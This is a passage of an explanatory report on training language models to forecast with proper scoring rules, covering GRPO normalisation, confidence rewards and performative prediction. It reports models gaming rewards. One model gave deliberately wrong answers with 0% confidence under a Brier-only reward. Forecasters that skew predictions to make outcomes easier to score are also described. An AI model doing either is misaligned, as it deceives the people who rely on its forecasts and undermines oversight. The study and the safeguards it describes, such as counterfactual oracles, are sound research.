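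As a result, the target rises as the reports move towards it. If the evidence supports 70% and the reports cluster around 70%, the target is about 84%. Once the reports reach 84%, the target is about 93%, and it keeps rising towards 100%. When reports are tightly clustered, the division in effect turns every proper rule into the linear rule from the first section, which rewards claims of certainty, so switching to another proper rule would not help.

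Several experiments have compared training with and without the division. Calibration error here is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Experiment | Measure | With division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereket and Leskovec, simulated questions | Calibration error | 0.239 | 0.002 |
| Bereket and Leskovec, gene experiments | Calibration error | 0.292 | 0.036 |
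| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket | Forecasts of 0–10% or 90–100% | 39.3% | 7.9% |
| Ye and colleagues, Brier reward | Squared error | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Ye and colleagues, logarithmic reward | Squared error | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Bereket and Leskovec's simulation closely matches the argument. Each question belonged to one of 20 categories, each with its own probability, and a simple model chose a forecast from 1% to 99%. With the division, the model ended up forecasting 99% in every category with a probability above one half and 1% in every category with a probability below it. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. In both experiments, the division hardly changed how often the model put more than 50% on the right outcome, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

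Ye and colleagues' figures add up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, and unreadable forecasts received the worst possible score. In the runs with the Brier reward, 121 of 3,188 forecasts were unreadable with the division and only 3 without it, which accounts for part of the gap between those runs. The runs with the logarithmic reward had 10 and 13 unreadable forecasts, so almost all of the gap between them comes from the probabilities themselves.

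With three or more outcomes, the division can also change which outcome looks most likely. Suppose the evidence supports probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the standard deviations are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The target is then 33%, 40% and 27%. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, however, the main effect was overconfidence.

Developers can leave out the division. Bereket and Leskovec also got well-calibrated forecasts from two other training methods that do not use it. Without the division, Turtel and colleagues' model sometimes mixed Chinese with English or wrote gibberish, so they added penalties for this.

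Levy instead trained small models to match the current Polymarket price on questions that were still open, which removed luck from the reward. Because the reward no longer depends on the outcome, dividing by the standard deviation affects the size of the updates for a question but not the best report. Levy found this more effective than training on outcomes and attributed the difference to the randomness of outcomes. His description of GRPO includes the division, so a shift in the best report when training on outcomes may also explain part of the difference. The drawback is that the best report is now the market price, including any errors in it.

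### Several forecasts of one event

Ye and colleagues developed AlphaBet, a training method in which a model forecasts the same event on several dates. They trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, with 3,965 forecasts to make in total. On each date, the model could search for and read only news published by then. Each forecast received its own Brier score once the outcome was known.

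This violates the premise that only one report counts, but it gives the model no reason to bluff. AlphaBet has no other trader to mislead, and the score of a later forecast does not depend on the earlier ones. A misreport on one date lowers the expected score for that date without raising any other, so the model's expected total is highest if every forecast is honest. This holds even though the same outcome decides all the scores, because the expected total is the sum of the expected scores whether or not the scores are related.

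The developers have to score each forecast separately. If they instead rewarded each forecast for its improvement over the model's previous one, as a market scoring rule would, the intermediate scores would cancel, and the total would depend only on the starting probability and the last forecast. A model that maximized its total reward would then have no incentive to forecast honestly before the last date.

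In one version of AlphaBet, the model kept a notebook from one date to the next. Its early notes could affect its later scores, but a misleading note would harm only the model's own forecasts. Training was also myopic, since the update for each date used only that date's reward, so the model received no credit for notes that proved useful later. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why the notebook did not help. On later events, training reduced the average squared error from 0.731 to 0.630 with the notebook and 0.626 without it. Training on only one date per event reduced it from 0.731 to 0.668.

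A proper rule rewards a report that matches the available evidence, but an agent that searches for news also affects what evidence it has. Ye and colleagues therefore tested searching and forecasting separately. They saved the articles that the model found before and after training, and had several models forecast from each set. The articles found after training reduced the squared error by 0.011 to 0.016. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained model's error was about 0.06 lower than the original's. Most of the improvement came from better probabilities, and a smaller part came from better searching.

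### Confidence in the model's own answers

Users may want to know how likely a model's answer is to be right. Developers can ask the model for an answer and a probability that this answer is correct, then score the probability. But the model chooses the answer, so it also chooses the event it forecasts.

If the Brier score is the only reward, the model does best to deliberately give a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns the best possible score of 0. The agent that predicts it will fail at a task and then gives up has the same incentive.

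Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a reward of 1 for a correct answer. With honest confidence, an answer that has probability p of being right then earns an average of

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected reward rises with p, the chance that the answer is right, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right and state its confidence honestly. A reward of 1 for a correct answer is the smallest that guarantees this for every p. If it were only 0.5, a deliberately wrong answer would beat any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right.

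The table shows the average reward for honest confidence under three schemes.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier alone | Brier plus 1 if correct | Logarithmic plus 1 if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer still beats a real answer that has a 50% chance of being right, and the real answer becomes the better choice only when that chance exceeds about 65%. Tripling the reward for correctness lowers this threshold to about 13%, but no finite reward removes it, just as no finite bonus always deters sabotage under this score. If the developers limited confidence to between 0.1% and 99.9%, a reward of about 7 would remove the threshold.

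Damani and colleagues tested these incentives on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They began with a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained only to answer correctly, which was right 63.0% of the time but almost always reported more than 90% confidence. When they trained it further on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. In a variant, the reward affected only the part of the output where the model assessed its confidence, so the model could not gain by changing its answer, and its accuracy was 62.0%.

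The combined reward worked better. Damani and colleagues trained a model on it from the start, and that model was right 62.1% of the time with a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the model trained only to be correct. On six other sets of questions, the calibration errors were 0.21 and 0.46, so the improvement only partly carried over.

The logarithmic version failed in one experiment but not in another. In the first, the model had to guess the next draw from five options with unknown probabilities, after seeing at most five earlier draws. It learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of deliberate errors. Damani and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The instructions may also have mattered, since the guessing task offered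 the invalid answer with 0% confidence as an option, while on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover this strategy itself.

### Does the choice of proper rule matter?

All strictly proper rules have the same best report, but training may stop before a model reaches it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B with five different rules and otherwise identical settings. They trained on 7,076 questions drawn from news events and tested the resulting models on another 965. They left out the division by the standard deviation. They also left out a common penalty for moving away from the original model, because it would reward forecasts for resembling the original model's as well as for being accurate.

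Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two rules came from the *beta family*, in which two numbers determine where on the probability scale errors count most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) probabilities near 50%.

| Reward in training | Squared error | Logarithmic score | Calibration error |
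|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 |

All five rules improved the forecasts. For comparison, a forecaster that always reported 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have had a squared error of 0.204. The trained models used low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, which suits events that usually do not happen. They differed from one another in how they spread their forecasts over the scale.

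The poor calibration under Beta(8,8) is what one would expect from its shape. The penalty for a small misreport is over 100,000 times larger near 50% than near 5%, so training barely rewarded the model for distinguishing an unlikely event from a very unlikely one. This explanation is tentative because the comparison includes only one training run with this rule.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times each with the Brier and logarithmic rewards. The average squared errors were 0.1662 and 0.1651, respectively, which reverses their order in the table, but runs with the same reward differed by more than the gap between these averages. The logarithmic reward kept its advantage in calibration, with an average calibration error of 0.043 against 0.066, although the two sets of runs overlapped.

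A statistical model of the errors showed a more consistent difference. Forecasts from Brier training contained more information about the outcomes, and those from logarithmic training had less random variation. A principal who can average many forecasts may therefore prefer Brier training, while one who acts on a single forecast may prefer logarithmic training. It is unknown whether these differences would appear with other models or questions.

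### Clipped scores and leaked outcomes

The logarithmic score is minus infinity if a forecaster assigns zero probability to what happens. Developers therefore limit the score, in ways that can make it improper. In their runs with the logarithmic reward, Ye and colleagues treated any probability below 0.1% for the actual outcome as 0.1%. Reporting 0% then scores the same as reporting 0.1% if the event happens, and earns a perfect score if it does not. The model therefore maximizes its expected score by reporting 0% for any event with a probability below about 0.27%, including a one-in-500 disaster. Ye and colleagues point out that this floor makes the score improper. Their main results are unaffected because they use the Brier score, which needs no floor.

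Turtel and colleagues instead limited every forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring it. The rule stays proper because a report of 0% no longer earns a perfect score, but it is no longer strictly proper because all reports from 0% to 0.1% score the same. Both kinds of limit make little difference for everyday questions, but they matter for rare events with serious consequences.

Training can also fail when outcomes leak to the model. A model that already knows the answer will honestly report a probability near 0% or 100%, so the scoring rule works as intended, but the model gets no practice at forecasting. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that a model's training text may already contain the answers to past questions. Ye and colleagues avoided this by training only on events that happened after their model's release.

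The evidence can also reveal the answer. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time after a certain phrase appears in the news. But in a quarter of the training questions containing the phrase, the article is misdated and was written after the event happened. The best report in training is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 100% = 70%, which is 10 percentage points too high for genuine forecasts. In the Polymarket experiment, Turtel and colleagues used another language model to find test questions with such articles and removed them.

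The choice of questions can reveal the outcome. If developers collect resolved questions in July, those asking whether something will happen by December will mostly be cases in which it has already happened. To avoid this, Turtel and colleagues tested their model only on questions that were due to close before they assembled the data. They also showed the model each training question only once, because it could remember the outcome on a second pass.

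Training on open questions, as *FutureWorld* does, removes the risk that the model has already seen the outcome, but developers have to wait for each question to resolve before they can give the reward.

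## When training rewards influence over events

A model trained on resolved questions cannot improve its score by influencing events that are already over. But developers may train a model on live forecasts that people read and act on, so the model affects the outcomes that determine its reward. Some training procedures reward this influence, while others give the model no credit for it even though the model can still change events.

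### Two ways to update the same forecast

Suppose again that publishing a forecast p gives an event the probability

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6).

The only accurate report is 60%, but 80% has the best expected Brier score because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

Let training start from a report of 70%, which gives the event a 64% chance. If the procedure holds this chance fixed while it adjusts the report, the expected score changes at a rate of

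2 × (0.64 − 0.70) = −0.12

as the report rises, so training lowers the report.

A training procedure that credits the report with its effect on the event adds a term to the rate at which the expected score changes with the report. Each extra percentage point in the report makes the event 0.4 percentage points more likely. At a report of 70%, the score is −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it does not, a difference of 0.40. Influence therefore adds 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16 to the rate, which rises from −0.12 to +0.04, so training raises the report.

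The table shows the reports if each step moves them by half of the rate.

| Step | Event's chance held fixed | Credit for influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 64% | 72% |
| 2 | 61.6% | 73.6% |
| 3 | 60.6% | 74.9% |
| 5 | 60.1% | 76.7% |
| 20 | 60.0% | 79.9% |

For any report p, the two rates are −1.2(p − 0.6) and −0.4(p − 0.8), which reach zero at 60% and 80%.

### When retraining leads to accurate forecasts

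Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, call a model *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the outcomes that follow from using the first. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper rule, the stable probability forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

Developers can reach such a forecast by *repeated risk minimisation*. They publish a forecast, fit a new one to the outcomes that followed, and repeat. Under any strictly proper rule, each new forecast equals the event's probability once the previous forecast was published, which gives the 70%, 64%, 61.6% sequence in the table.

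Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and outcomes respond weakly enough to the model. For one event under the Brier score, the response is weak enough if the slope of f stays between −1 and 1. They prove a similar result, under a stricter condition, for *repeated gradient descent*, which takes only a small step in each round.

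If the event's probability jumps at some forecast, retraining may never settle. In the Covid example, where policymakers act on any forecast above 50%, the forecast alternates between 0% and 100%. Retraining may also fail to settle when forecasts are strongly self-defeating. If the event's probability were always 1 − p for a forecast of p, retraining from 90% would alternate between 10% and 90%, but moving the forecast only halfway each time would reach the fixed point of 50% in one step.

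The same researchers use a biased coin to show how far a stable forecast can be from the best-scoring one. Suppose a forecast of 50% gives the event a chance of 0.5 + μ, and f has slope ε. The stable forecast is then 0.5 + μ/(1 − ε), and the best-scoring forecast is 0.5 + μ/(1 − 2ε). In the central example, μ is 0.06 and ε is 0.4, so the stable forecast is 60% and the best-scoring one is 80%. With a slope of only 0.1, they would be 56.7% and 57.5%.

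The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models induce. A developer who wants the lowest loss may therefore count 80% as a success. Some methods look for the lowest loss by estimating how a model affects outcomes.

Training with the event's chance held fixed does not guarantee a good outcome when more than one forecast would prove accurate if made. In the bank example, the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Retraining from 55% leads down to 10%, while retraining from 65% leads up to 90%. The procedure does not favour the more predictable outcome, but an arbitrary starting point can still determine whether the bank suffers a run.

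The convergence proofs also assume a kind of convexity that neural networks generally lack. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by letting outcomes depend on a network's predictions rather than directly on its parameters.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe another way to get accurate forecasts, *no-regret learning*. A method has no regret if its average score eventually matches or exceeds that of the best comparison forecaster. The comparison forecaster knows the event's chance after each published forecast, but its own reports don't affect events. Someone who always publishes 80% scores 0.0144 less per event than the comparison forecaster, which reports 68%, while someone who always publishes 60% has no regret. If scores have bounded variance and f and the expected scores are continuous, average regret goes to zero if and only if the average forecasting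 error does. The forecasts may still keep moving between fixed points instead of converging.

Regret depends on whether its definition lets the comparison forecaster's reports influence events too. If it does, publishing 60% would carry a regret of 0.008 per event, because publishing 80% would have scored that much better.

Markets with many small traders also come close to a fixed point. Suppose the published forecast is the average of the traders' reports and each trader receives its own Brier score. In the central example, one trader would report 80%, two traders would report 65% each, and ten traders would report 60.7% each. The proof assumes that all traders know f and report once, at the same time. Oesterheld and colleagues do not determine what happens when traders report repeatedly.

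### Reinforcement learning on published forecasts

Publishing forecasts during training does not by itself reward influence. Suppose a model has published 80%, and the developer asks how its score for the outcome that occurred would have changed with a slightly different report. If the event happened, the answer pushes the report up at a rate of 0.4. If it did not, the answer pushes the report down at a rate of 1.6. The event happens 68% of the time, so the average is

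0.68 × 0.4 − 0.32 × 1.6 = −0.24,

and the report falls. This calculation takes each outcome as given, so on average it matches the procedure that leads to 60%.

Language models usually write their forecasts as text, however, and reinforcement learning strengthens whichever answers scored higher. Suppose a model publishes 60% for some events and 80% for other, similar events. The 60% forecasts score −0.240 on average and the 80% forecasts score −0.232, so training reinforces 80%. The developer does not need to know f or calculate a gradient through the world. The published forecast has already changed the outcome by the time she computes the reward, so the reward includes the benefit of that change.

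Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this holds for *policy gradients*, the family of methods that reinforce sampled answers in this way. It also holds for *Q-learning*, which estimates the average reward of each possible report and chooses the report with the highest estimate.

The signal can be weak because the difference of 0.008 is small compared with the random variation in individual scores. The difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 5,500 events with each report. Influence over a few isolated questions may therefore have little effect on training. A model would receive a clearer signal if it made many forecasts with similar effects, or if its forecasts affected events more strongly.

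Comparing several forecasts of the same event can remove the reward for influence. Suppose a model samples forecasts of 60% and 80%, and the developer publishes one at random but scores both against the same outcome, as she could with GRPO. If she publishes 80%, the event has a 68% chance, and the 60% forecast has an expected score 0.008 better than the 80% forecast. If she publishes 60%, the 60% forecast is better by 0.04. A more predictable outcome no longer gives the published forecast the same advantage, because the other forecast benefits too.

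Subtracting the group's average score thus works like zero-sum scoring. Dividing by the standard deviation, which this calculation leaves out, would bring back the bias towards extreme forecasts. The result also depends on scoring every answer against the same outcome. If each answer led to its own outcome, as in a simulator, the comparison would again favour 80%.

### Four routes to influence

Hudson lists four ways a forecaster could come to exploit its influence even if developers never run a gradient through its effect on events.

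One is *search*. A model may compare possible reports and choose the one with the highest expected score, either because developers designed it to or because it learned to. If it can predict how people will respond, it can find the 80% report even if training never rewarded it for influence.

A model may also generalise badly from historical data. On resolved questions, a model that reports its belief and one that reports whatever will score best give identical answers, since neither can change the outcome. Their answers differ only once people start to act on the forecasts, when one reports 60% and the other 80%. A developer therefore cannot tell from a perfect record on historical questions which kind of model she has. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that supervised training on past data may produce a model that ignores its own influence, but warn that a model may pursue a different objective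 on new predictions.

*Selection between models* can reward influence even if each model's training does not. If a developer runs one model in each of several cities and keeps the one with the best live score, a model that reports 80% has an advantage over one that reports 60%. Hudson adds that economic competition could have the same effect, for example if customers move to the forecasting company with the best record. The advantage largely disappears if all the models forecast the same events, because they all benefit from a more predictable outcome.

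The remaining way training could reward influence is development without gradients. An evolutionary method that keeps whatever scored well would keep a model that made the world easier to predict as readily as one that understood it. Hudson does not say which gradient-free methods developers might use, and they currently train language models mainly with gradients.

### Early experiments on hidden incentives

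Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested selection between models directly. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it did not exist, and *revealed* if the learner starts acting on it. They worried that a harmless-looking change to the training method could reveal a hidden incentive.

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But whenever the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other was not random in the next round. The learner could therefore make the next round easier by accepting a slightly larger squared error, about 0.25 more, in the current one.

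With ordinary gradient descent, the learners almost never learned to do this. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed present accuracy for easier predictions later, even though the definition of a good prediction had not changed.

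In the second test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It was supposed to care only about its present reward.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. Cooperating is like making a forecast that scores worse today but makes tomorrow's event more predictable. A simple policy-gradient learner defected, as intended, but population-based training again often led to cooperation.

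Q-learning sometimes failed even without selection between learners. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, even though the researchers had set the value of future rewards to zero. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly receives 0 for cooperating after cooperation and −0.5 for defecting after defection, so cooperation looks at least as good as defection. Setting the value of future rewards to zero is therefore not always enough to make a learner myopic.

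Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner gets the benefit of each sacrifice. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection after every round, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work in the third experiment, a simulated news service. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations became less likely to return. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and narrowed the range of users faster. When learners were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused larger changes only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weak learners could not exploit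 the incentive.

These experiments show that selection can reveal a hidden incentive, but only in toy settings. The learners were very small, and the researchers built the opportunities for influence into the environments. Hudson's experiments with steering were also small simulations, and the convergence theorems describe idealised forecasters. No published experiment, including in 2025 and 2026, appears to have trained a language model on forecasts with real or simulated influence and measured whether it learns to exploit that influence.

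*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests a simple test of whether an existing model considers how its predictions affect events. Researchers ask the model which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They ask once after saying that they will try to do whatever it predicts, and again after saying that they will ignore its answer. If the model favours simple experiments, whose results are easier to predict, only when the researchers say they will follow its prediction, that suggests it is taking its influence into account.

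In a training experiment, researchers could use the function f to simulate events whose chances depend on a language model's forecasts. They could train one copy of the model with a separate outcome for each answer and another with shared outcomes, then see whether the reports move towards 80% or 60%. Testing both copies on new events whose chances respond differently to forecasts would show whether they had learned a habit or a general strategy.

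### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

Developers can also keep a forecaster's influence from affecting its reward. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*. With some small probability, the system hides the oracle's forecast from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the forecast automatically. Otherwise, people read the forecast and the oracle gets zero reward.

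Nobody reads the forecasts that are scored, so those forecasts cannot influence events through their readers. Under a proper scoring rule, the oracle therefore does best by reporting how likely the event is if nobody sees its answer. This holds for ordinary gradient descent, for reinforcement learning, and for a model that searches for the highest reward.

The drawback is that most forecasts provide no training signal. If the system hides one forecast in 100, the developer needs 100 questions for each score. After a forecast is hidden, she also has to let events happen without seeing it. For example, if she asks whether a medical treatment will work, she must be willing to test it without seeing the answer.

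If an answer is hidden, she also must not ask another oracle the same question, because the original oracle might anticipate this and forecast what will happen after people read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scoring system.

Their small experiment shows what the principal gives up. A simple neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6 without a published prediction, the trained oracle says 6, and the company then earns

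0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

The accurate published prediction would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

Heitzig raises this objection to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. It matters less when the principal wants a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because someone acts on them. An oracle that reports the chance of an epidemic if nobody is warned gives policymakers a reason to prevent it. But a depositor who wants to know whether her bank is about to fail needs the chance of failure after the forecast appears.

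*Counterfactual Planning* also describes a version that hides answers only in the system's planning model, so people can read every real answer. The system then depends on that model to predict what would have happened if no one had read the answer.

Hiding the scored forecasts does not remove every reward for influence, because published forecasts could make later events more predictable and so raise the scores of later hidden forecasts. An oracle that maximises only its present reward gains nothing by doing this, but selection between models might still favour those that do it, as happened in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. To prevent this, a developer also has to stop the effects of earlier forecasts from determining which models she keeps.

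*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader restriction called *consequence-invariant* training, in which a fixed dataset and a set of prior beliefs determine all the updates. Developers may not use the results of a model's published predictions to train it or to choose its successors. This rules out reinforcement learning on live forecasts and choosing models by their live scores.

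Bengio and colleagues prove that under their assumptions, such training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor. They argue that to cause serious harm despite a safety check, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns should be rare at the start of training, and training would not directly reward them. They give the same answer to the worry that a model could learn to search for influence from historical data alone. The argument depends on how rare those patterns are, which they have not measured in a trained system. They also specify the step that prepares the dataset only as a list of requirements.

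Even a predictor trained this way may have several possible forecasts, each of which would come true if issued. According to Heitzig, the proposal currently leaves the choice among them to audited human judgement.
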